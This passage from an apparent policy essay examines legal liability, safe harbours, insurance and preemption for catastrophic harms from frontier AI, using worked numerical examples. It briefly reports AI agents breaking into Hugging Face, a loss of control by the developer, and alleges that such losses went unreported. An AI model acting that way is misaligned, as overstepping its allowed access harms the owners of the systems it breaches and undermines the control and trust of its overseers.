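| Risk assessment | 6 | 3 companies | 2 companies | 4 companies |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4 companies | 3 companies | 2 companies |
| Information sharing | 10 | 3 companies | 6 companies | None |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), eight of the nine companies got a better grade for information sharing than for risk assessment, and the ninth got the same grade for both. The two areas use different indicators, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the worry that telling people about safety work is easier than doing it. The index also found that even the fuller protocols five companies had recently published had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter liability, so its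 conclusions call for some caution, although outside experts gave the grades.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures openness more broadly, including what companies disclose about their training data and the use of their models. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline, after an improvement the year before. Part of the fall may be because the index added indicators and companies in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14. Openness is different from the management of catastrophic risk, and IBM has the top score even though it isn't among the companies building the most powerful models.

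None of these gradings, and apparently no other study, tested whether companies with better reports have fewer accidents. OpenAI came second in the July index, and its agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, so a company can get a comparatively good grade and still have a serious loss of control. This doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, because it is only one incident and OpenAI may test more dangerous systems than companies that scored lower.

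### Broken promises and revised ones

Some alleged breaches are easy to check. Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments. SB 3444 requires the transparency report at the time of release, so a developer that delayed like this would have lost its defence, unless an exception applied. Defenders of the bill can fairly say that a court could settle such a question quickly.

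It can be much harder to decide whether a developer followed its protocol. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own protocol required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking its protocol. It said the safeguards were necessary only when such a model could also act by itself over long periods, but accepted that its wording was ambiguous. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation. Judges usually read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could tell them to read safety protocols the same way, so that vague wording would no longer help the developer.

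Reports can also leave things out. If California's attorney general is right about how many losses of control OpenAI left unreported, readers of its reports had incomplete information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced a similar general finding about eight companies from the previous edition of the institute's index.

A developer can also withdraw a promise it doesn't want to keep. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in version 3.0 of its safety protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor,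 Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful ones may take the lead and the world may be no safer. Announcing a change openly is also better than quietly breaking a promise, and the new version commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports. But SB 3444 would treat the old and new policies alike, because it doesn't require developers to promise a pause and would judge them only against whatever protocol they had. SB 53 at least requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their protocols.

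### Three older safe harbours

Legislatures have traded legal protection for safety measures before, usually on stricter conditions.

Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to tort claims that they failed to prevent a data breach. To use it, a business must have created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme. The defence resembles SB 3444, except that outsiders write the framework, the business has to keep following its programme, and a court can examine whether the programme suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

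Courts seem to have applied the Ohio defence rarely, if ever, so it is hard to tell whether it has improved security. Other states have adopted versions of varying strength. Connecticut's protects a business only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill in 2024, saying it would encourage businesses to do the minimum.

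Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, because companies feared that one failure of an anti-terrorism product could bankrupt them. The seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines the product and the evidence that it works. If the department "designates" the product, the seller's liability after an act of terrorism can't exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry, and victims can't get punitive damages. The department can also "certify" a product after a further review of whether it will perform as intended and is safe to use. The seller then has a defence that victims can defeat only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the application.

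The department has approved hundreds of products and services, so companies value the protection, but how well it works after an attack is unknown. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM Resorts sued more than 1,000 victims, asking courts to declare that the act protected it on the grounds that its security contractor had a certification. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court decided the question.

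The SAFETY Act is the closest precedent for protecting developers against claims arising from a catastrophe. But under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security examines a particular product for a particular purpose, such as a scanner that detects explosives. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its developer may change it many times a year.

From 1996, Michigan law shielded drug companies from liability for injuries from a drug that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, if the drug and its label complied with the approval. Approval normally required clinical trials, often on thousands of patients. Such trials were far stronger evidence than a safety report, but they were still not enough to prevent serious harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2011 a Michigan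 court held that the immunity barred even the state from recovering the public money it had spent on Vioxx.

The Michigan law made an exception for companies that had withheld information from the FDA or misled it. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that injured people couldn't use this exception unless the federal government had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left the conflict unresolved. A safe harbour that relies on federal testing of AI models could lead to the same dispute if a developer misled the testers.

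Supporters hoped that the immunity would keep drug companies in Michigan. Pfizer still announced in 2007 that it would close its large research site in Ann Arbor, though one company's decision is weak evidence of the law's effect. The legislature repealed the immunity in 2023. No reliable study seems to have established whether the immunity led to more new drugs or more injuries.

### Matching the reward to the proof

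A legislature designing a safe harbour has to choose what a developer must do and what the developer gets in return. The condition can be publication alone, adherence to a plan, an outside audit, or official approval. The reward can be a right to use compliance as evidence of care, a presumption of care, a limit on damages, or immunity. The table arranges the laws and proposals by their main condition and the strength of their reward.

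| Condition | Evidence of care | Presumption of care | Limit on damages | Immunity or a full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to a plan | Ordinary tort law | | Connecticut (no punitive damages) | Ohio; SB 3444 (adherence before release only) |
| Outside audit or certificate | SB 813 as signed | SB 813 as amended in 2025 | | SB 813's first AI version; Ball's plan (misuse only) |
| Official approval | | | SAFETY Act designation | SAFETY Act certification; Michigan until its repeal |

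No law in the table rewards a developer just for publishing, but SB 3444 comes close when the developer writes an undemanding protocol. Its reward is also one of the largest, and it applies to the gravest harms.

A sensible rule is to give developers stronger legal protection only for meeting conditions that better separate careful developers from careless ones. On the invented figures above, 87% of developers that have passed an audit are careful. That justifies a presumption of care rather than immunity, because victims of the other 13% could still recover by proving carelessness, whereas immunity would leave them with nothing. Among developers that have only published a protocol and followed it, 67% are careful, which justifies little more than letting the jury see the protocol.

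Legislators also have to specify how strong a presumption is. Under the 2025 amendment to SB 813, a victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That wouldn't have been much of an obstacle for patients with a credible expert and the developer's test results. A law could instead require clear and convincing evidence, which would protect developers more but defeat some deserving claims.

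The value of an audit depends on the auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee shared Ball's worry about lenient certifiers. It noted that SB 813's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and that applicants for that role would have audited their own independence from the AI industry. In addition to its rule on fees, the version that Governor Newsom signed requires the state agency to develop procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest or false statements.

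A well-known auditor can miss a fraud, as the German firm TÜV Rheinland did when it certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. French courts later held TÜV liable to many of the women who had received the implants. Making AI auditors liable for careless work would give them a reason to look harder, but it might leave few firms willing to do audits.

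Developers may resist audits that bring no immunity. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement because of industry opposition, according to the Transformer article that Miller reprints. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires such audits, so the largest developers may now accept more scrutiny than SB 3444 offered.

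Official approval would provide the best evidence if the officials had enough time and expertise, but it would be the slowest option. An agency that took six months to examine a model would often approve one that the developer had already replaced. Approval might work better for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping with pathogens, where evaluators could repeat the same tests on each new version.

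For the largest disasters, a limit on damages has an advantage over immunity, because the developer knows the most it could lose but still has to pay for carelessness. In the hospital case, however, a $1 billion limit would mean that the $20 million precaution reduced the developer's expected damages by only $6 million a year, so liability alone would no longer make it worth buying. To give the developer a reason to take the precaution, a legislature would have to set the limit above $3.3 billion or require the precaution in some other way.

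## Whether liability works when losses exceed what a developer can pay

Even where no statute limits damages, a company can't pay more than it has. A developer is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Some of its victims' losses then go uncompensated, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) compared how different liability rules work in this situation and found that the rule that seems toughest is not always the most effective.

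### The hospital developer with $2.5 billion

In Shavell's model, a company treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Someone who owns $30,000, for example, takes the same care to avoid an accident whether it would make them liable for $30,000 or $100,000. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L,

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. A strictly liable company whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x) × y instead, if it cares only about averages. It therefore tends to take too little care.

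Suppose the victims of the hospital attack could collect at most $2.5 billion from the developer, half of the $5 billion loss. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay them, in millions of dollars a year, with and without the $20 million precaution.

| Rule | Without the precaution | With it | Saving | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 25 | 10 | 15 | No |
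| Negligence | 25 | 0 | 25 | Yes |
| Negligence, if courts charge only the harm the missing precaution caused | 15 | 0 | 15 | No |
| SB 3444's immunity | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Under strict liability, a developer that could pay for the full $5 billion loss would buy the precaution, because it would cut expected liability by $30 million a year. A developer that could pay only $2.5 billion would save half as much, which is less than the precaution costs, so it would not buy it. Negligence works better because a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so buying it removes the developer's entire expected liability of $25 million a year.

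That result assumes that a careless developer pays for every attack. The precaution would have stopped six attacks in ten, so the victims of all ten might win under the more-likely-than-not standard. If a court could tell from computer records which six it would have stopped, the developer would owe damages only for those. The law professor Marcel Kahan described this limit on negligence liability in 1989. In this example, the limit reduces what the developer saves by taking the precaution to $15 million, so better evidence about causation could make the developer less careful.

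Under SB 3444, a developer that had met the bill's conditions would not reduce its liability by paying for a precaution, unless the precaution were so cheap that omitting it would be reckless.

On these figures, strict liability makes the precaution worth buying if victims can collect more than $3.3 billion from the developer, and negligence does so above $2 billion. Negligence therefore has an advantage only when the amount they can collect is between those two figures, and neither rule is enough below $2 billion. Negligence also needs fairly reliable courts. A developer that could pay in full would buy the precaution if it expected victims to win more than 40% of the time, but a developer with only $2.5 billion at stake would have to expect them to win more than 80% of the time.

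Strict liability can also fail to deter a developer with limited assets from releasing a model that would leave society worse off. The release worth $35 million a year to the developer would again be profitable, because the developer would skip the precaution and expect to pay only $25 million. Society would lose $15 million a year, compared with $5 million under negligence.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) shows that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than a negligence rule. Money a company spends on safety is no longer available to its victims if it goes bankrupt, so the victims in effect pay part of the safety bill. In the hospital case, this saves the developer only about $80,000 a year (0.4% of $20 million), far too little to change its decision.

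### How much developers could pay

A developer's bank balance is a poor measure of what victims could collect. Lenders whose loans are secured on particular assets, such as data centres, are normally paid from those assets before accident victims. But if the business is still valuable after the disaster, its shareholders would rather raise money to pay the victims than lose the company in bankruptcy. The amount victims collect therefore depends heavily on whether investors and customers stay.

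Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that many start-ups could not. He is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had little to sell except their software and staff but might persuade investors to put in more money.

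His figures date from the middle of 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Both companies have grown much larger since. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 as $852 billion. Reuters also reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Revenue is not profit, and a valuation can collapse after a disaster, but either company now looks able to pay a $5 billion judgment. Anthropic stayed in business after agreeing in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors.

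The table gives rough judgements about who could pay for losses of different sizes.

| Loss | Example | Small start-up | OpenAI or Anthropic | Alphabet or Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | The hospital attack | No | Probably | Yes |
| $20 billion | Trout's estimate of the most insurers could cover | No | Probably, if investors stay | Yes |
| $90 billion | Damage to the public from the Fukushima nuclear disaster | No | Doubtful | Probably, over several years |
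| $1 trillion | 100,000 deaths at $10 million each | No | No | Doubtful |

The example of a developer with $2.5 billion therefore fits smaller companies better than the market leaders, which face the same problem only when losses are much larger. A large company can also create the problem deliberately by putting a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

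Trout no longer thinks judgment-proofness is the main reason developers take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and rivals' ability to benefit from a company's safety research without paying for it. He is probably right about a $20 billion loss at the largest companies. But if founders are as overconfident as he says, they will also underestimate their chance of being sued, so ordinary liability deters them less than the calculations above suggest.

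### What studies of liability have found

There have been no frontier AI catastrophes, so nobody can measure how liability affects them. Economists have instead studied places where lawmakers changed liability rules for more common accidents.

Medicine has the most evidence on how liability changes behaviour. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) compared elderly heart patients in American states that had limited malpractice liability with those in states that had not, using records from 1984, 1987 and 1990. Direct limits, such as caps on damages, reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that some of the care given under fuller liability protected doctors more than patients.

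A later study by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber examines immunity more directly. Active-duty members of the American armed forces can't sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Frakes and Gruber used this difference and the closure of some base hospitals to estimate that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. However, the government pays successful malpractice claims against military doctors, so these doctors had less money at stake than most defendants, whether or not the patient could sue.

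Other results give less support to immunity. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied American births from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering increased complications in labour and procedures such as caesarean sections. Complications fell when states stopped making one defendant pay for another's share of the blame, which tied each doctor's liability more closely to that doctor's own conduct. The details of a liability rule can therefore matter as much as how much liability it imposes.

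In 1994, Congress passed a law that generally protects manufacturers of small aircraft from lawsuits once an aircraft is 18 years old. American production had fallen from about 17,800 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994, then rose to about 2,800 in 2000. Cessna, which had stopped making piston aircraft in 1986, started again. The increase fits the manufacturers' complaint that liability was destroying their industry, but the economy also grew strongly in the late 1990s, so we can't tell from the production figures alone how much the law contributed.

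In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the age limit to study safety and found that an aircraft's chance of an accident fell once its manufacturer was no longer liable. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care when they can't expect compensation from the manufacturer. This explanation can't apply to hospital patients, who have no way to protect themselves from an AI agent, though it might apply to a hospital's computer department. The study also follows aircraft designed years earlier, so it can't show whether the law made new designs less safe.

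The clearest evidence that liability can reduce innovation comes from a study of medical implants. Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of them failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents before and after these events and found that implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices, although patents for the materials did not fall significantly.

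When Vitek went bankrupt and couldn't pay the people harmed by its implants, they sued its supplier, DuPont. A frontier developer could face similar suits if a small company used its model to build a faulty agent and couldn't pay the victims. DuPont could easily give up its tiny income from implants, but selling access to models is a frontier developer's main business. The developer would therefore be less likely to stop selling access altogether, though it might refuse to serve its riskiest customers.

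The effect on innovation also depends on how much liability costs companies. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) studied American manufacturers and found that average liability costs were associated with about 15% more research spending relative to sales, apparently because companies worked on safer designs. At very high liability costs, the relationship reversed. A law that applies only to catastrophes could fall on either side of that point, since a developer's expected cost may be modest even if a single claim could be ruinous.

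All these industries have many accidents, so doctors and manufacturers face claims regularly, insurers can set prices from past claims, and researchers can count injuries before and after a law changes. An AI developer, careful or not, might operate for ten years without a catastrophe. The evidence supports taking effects on innovation seriously and designing liability rules carefully, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much any rule would reduce the chance of a rare AI disaster.

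### Making developers buy insurance

A developer with $2.5 billion has little reason to insure voluntarily. Without the precaution, full cover for the hospital attack would cost at least $50 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $25 million a year without insurance. Half of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A legislature can require insurance so that more of the victims are compensated. This could also make the developer more careful, depending on whether the insurer can tell if it has taken the precaution.

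Suppose the law requires insurance for the full $5 billion and the insurer charges a fair price. If the insurer can check whether the developer has bought the precaution, buying it cuts the premium from $50 million to $20 million. The developer then saves $30 million, which is the precaution's full value to society. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the developer saves nothing. It might then be less careful than if it had no insurance and its own $2.5 billion at risk.

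According to Trout, Weil would prefer insurance to pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. In the hospital case, the developer would risk its own $2.5 billion and the insurer would cover the next $2.5 billion. The precaution would then save the strictly liable developer $15 million even if the insurer didn't notice it, and $30 million if the insurer adjusted the premium.

A legislature could instead require each developer to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a rule can keep out companies that should be in the market. A start-up that bought the precaution and could afford the remaining $20 million a year in expected harm would be shut out if the law required $5 billion in assets. With insurance, it could pay the $20 million a year instead of holding the $5 billion.

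Texas has tried something similar with oil and gas producers, who could previously escape the cost of cleaning up old wells by going bankrupt. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines a state rule that made them post bonds or other financial security. Under the rule, small producers caused less environmental damage and produced less, and most of their lost output moved to larger companies with better records. This is good evidence that the judgment-proof problem affects real companies and that a financial requirement can reduce it. However, an insurer would find it much harder to judge an unreleased AI model than an inspector does to judge an oil well, because inspectors know what a safe well looks like.

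Shavell lists alternatives that don't depend on insurers. Lawmakers could make a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which would help stop companies from moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. They could also order developers to take specific precautions, or threaten their executives with prison. Direct orders can solve the hospital developer's problem immediately if regulators know that the $20 million precaution exists and works. But a developer that obeys still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may release models whose total costs exceed their benefits.

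### What insurers will sell

Most businesses that use AI probably have some cover for its everyday mistakes under policies written for other risks. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false answers and copyright claims. Very few policies mention AI, so insurers could dispute a claim, although courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour.

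Insurers have begun to remove that uncertainty, often by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An executive at Aon, a large insurance broker, told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but feared a single model's mistake causing thousands of losses at once.

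Other companies have started selling insurance for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected and a customer sues. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. These products are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI tools, and they cover fairly ordinary failures.

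Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer could use the infrastructure exclusion to refuse to pay for the hospital attack. Policies also limit payment for each underlying error, so 140 lawsuits over one attack could count as a single claim.

Large developers can apparently buy little cover compared with the losses legislators have in mind. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although someone familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 6% of the hospital loss. Insurers told Trout that they might sell each developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of perhaps 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects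 the market to fail much above $500 million because hardly any insurers would sell that much cover.

Insurers have coped better with risks they already knew about than with complete surprises. The 2017 cyberattacks WannaCry and NotPetya cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only about a third of American cyber insurance premiums. The September 11 attacks, by contrast, caught insurers unprepared, and many stopped covering terrorism. The Hugging Face intrusion may eventually make AI easier to insure, because it gave insurers a real loss of control to study, but in the short run it gives them another reason to exclude AI from their policies.

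### Price-Anderson, layer by layer

The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies can owe the public for an accident but ensures that a large amount of money is available up to that limit.

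The table shows who would pay after an accident at one of today's commercial reactors, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158.0 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
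| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, up to $7.9 million for each reactor | About $750 million | About $16.3 billion |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount | No fixed total |

Only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the first layer. That layer's $500 million limit applies over the life of the policy, so earlier claims can reduce the cover left for later ones. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025. That is 0.22% of the cover, compared with the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested to Trout for AI.

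In the second layer, reactor owners pay nothing until an accident uses up the first. They then share the cost equally, regardless of who was to blame. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor. This limit protects the owners' finances, but victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for the full $15 billion.

Victims don't have to work out which company caused the accident, because the reactor's owner takes on the liability of its suppliers too. The owner also gives up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was well within the first layer, and no American accident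 has yet reached the second.

The Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Act's limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the Act a subsidy because owners don't pay to insure against the very worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims might get less, and later, from an ordinary lawsuit against a bankrupt power company. Both can be right, since the Act improves compensation for large accidents while sparing the industry part of the cost of enormous ones.

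### Would a nuclear-style scheme work for AI?

Trout first argued for adapting this scheme to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He proposed compulsory insurance and strict, capped and exclusive liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. One of his reasons is the winner's curse, in which the companies that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance premiums would make them pay for the risk every year, whatever they believe about it.

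Trout's 2025 article warns that if lawmakers required about $100 million of cover from a wide range of AI companies and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes and concentrate on routine claims. The largest companies would use "captives", insurers they own, so no outsider would check their work. Trout would instead require a minimum of about $2 billion of cover from the few companies at the frontier. The policies would have to include biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and a company could not use a captive that insured only itself.

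Since ordinary insurers won't sell $2 billion of cover, Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers refused, the government could force insurers to cover the risk together. At the 6% to 10% rates insurers mentioned for smaller policies, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The leading developers could afford that, but many smaller ones couldn't, so Trout suggests their required cover could depend on the scale of their activities.

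The biggest difference from nuclear power is the number of companies. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, while six frontier developers would have to pay $2.5 billion each. Sharing the cost also gives each developer less reason to be careful. If six developers copied the nuclear scheme, each carrying $500 million of insurance and splitting any further losses equally, each would owe $750 million after the hospital attack. A developer that bought the $20 million precaution would save only $4.5 million a year in expected shared payments, plus $3 million in premiums if the insurer noticed the precaution and lowered its price, while the other five would save $22.5 million between them.

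The scheme would therefore encourage care only if the other developers could insist on the precaution. Nuclear companies did something similar after Three Mile Island by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares good practice. When one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its concerns to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's senior executives lost their jobs. However, power companies mostly served different regions, so they could open their plants to each other without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, and they would need protection from competition law before agreeing on how fast or how widely to release models.

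A specialised insurer could inspect developers without revealing their secrets to rivals. Trout's critics, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff, doubt that it would know what to look for, because cyber insurers have struggled to tell which companies are secure. Trout replies that an insurer can demand proven safeguards even if it can't price every risk, and that charging more for wider use of a model would still discourage excessive releases. His reply is more convincing about how widely developers release models than about how safely they build them, which is where the hospital precaution would matter.

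Trout also notes that under negligence, a single insurer covering the whole industry can avoid claims by keeping safety standards low, because courts compare a developer with the rest of its industry. The insurer may not want to fund research that would make everyone's current precautions look careless. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for accidents whether or not the developer was careless, so it gains from preventing them. Compulsory insurance would thus remove strict liability's main weakness in Shavell's calculation, if the insurer could judge how careful each developer was.

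### Caps and public funds

A cap can make a huge liability insurable, because insurers know the most they could have to pay. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a statutory cap does little to weaken deterrence if it is well above what they could pay and they have to insure up to it. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers take greater care, though it might make them release less. A low cap without compulsory insurance would be much worse for victims, since it could protect money the developer had and could have used to compensate them.

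Kierans and colleagues point out that limiting liability doesn't limit the harm itself. They still see a use for caps, because developers might accept outside certification of their safety work in exchange. That would be better for the hospital patients than immunity, although how much it helped them would depend on the size of the cap and on what the certifier examined.

Public funds can pay victims when neither a developer nor an insurer will, but they usually charge everyone at the same rate. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. If the hospital developer paid a flat $20 million a year into an AI fund that replaced its liability, the precaution would save it no money. To make the precaution worthwhile,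 the government would have to lower the charge by more than $20 million for developers that took it, and it would face the same problem as an insurer in checking that they had.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether it is fair for taxpayers to cover risks that private AI companies take for profit. Governments can justify compensating people injured by vaccines because vaccination protects everyone, but the justification is less obvious for AI. Funding compensation through a levy on developers would mostly resolve this objection, until a disaster empties the fund. Tran also notes that AI can injure people in several countries, some with weak insurance markets and courts, so a fund limited to Americans would leave out many victims.

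### Making developers pay for near misses

Insurance and public funds have limits too, and no court could award damages after human extinction. Weil would therefore let courts act earlier, by adding punitive damages when a developer causes a harm it can pay for but the same failure could easily have caused one it couldn't. These damages would be for the larger risk and would not require malice or recklessness, as punitive damages usually do under American law.

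Suppose that for every catastrophic hospital attack there are ten smaller break-ins with the same cause, each doing $10 million of harm. The precaution cuts the yearly chance of a smaller break-in from 10% to 4%. The developer can pay only half of the $5 billion catastrophe, leaving $2.5 billion unpaid. Spreading that amount over the ten smaller break-ins gives punitive damages of $250 million for each.

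The strictly liable developer would now expect the precaution to save it $15 million in damages for catastrophes, $600,000 in ordinary damages for smaller break-ins, and $15 million in punitive damages. The total of $30.6 million equals the full reduction in harm, so the developer would buy the precaution.

Courts would find this hard to apply because they would have to estimate how many near misses there are for each disaster, when the disaster may never have happened. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. In this example they are 25 times as large. If a court allowed only $90 million for each near miss, the precaution would save $21 million a year, barely more than it costs. Some states, including California, forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so small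 developers might be unable to pay even these.

Weil's proposal also depends on someone being hurt enough to sue, and on the incident becoming known. A developer that expects to pay $250 million for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it, and California's attorney general already accuses OpenAI of leaving most of its losses of control out of its public reports. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would do little to discourage such concealment. A legislature that adopted Weil's idea would need a much larger penalty for hiding an incident, or a lower award against developers that reported one promptly.

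## Whether federal law should replace state liability rules

State law would govern punitive damages for near misses, as it would nearly every other claim the hospital patients could bring. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule known as preemption. Congress could therefore end the patients' lawsuit by preempting the state law behind it, without calling this immunity for the developer.

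### How a ban on state "requirements" can end a lawsuit

Federal law can preempt state law expressly, when a statute lists the kinds of state law it displaces. It can also do so by implication, for example when a company can't obey both or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

The Supreme Court considered express preemption in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a suit against several cigarette makers that Rose Cipollone's family continued after she died of lung cancer. A 1969 federal law barred any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. Six justices agreed that these words could cover damages, because having to pay damages changes a company's behaviour much as a regulation would. The family could therefore no longer argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried clearer warnings, though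 they could still sue for fraud. The Court held that the 1965 version of the law, which only stopped states from requiring particular statements, did not bar damages claims.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The FDA had approved the device after a detailed review, and federal law barred states from adding any "requirement" of their own for such devices. Eight of the nine justices held that this law blocked the patient's negligence and strict liability claims, even though Congress had given him no federal claim to replace them. He could have sued only over a breach of the federal requirements.

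Other wording has left state lawsuits in place. A federal boating law barred states from enforcing their own safety "law or regulation", but in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Court unanimously let a man sue over the propeller that killed his wife. It read the phrase as meaning statutes and regulations, not common law (the law that judges make by deciding cases). The boating law also had a saving clause, a provision that preserves other law, which covered common-law liability.

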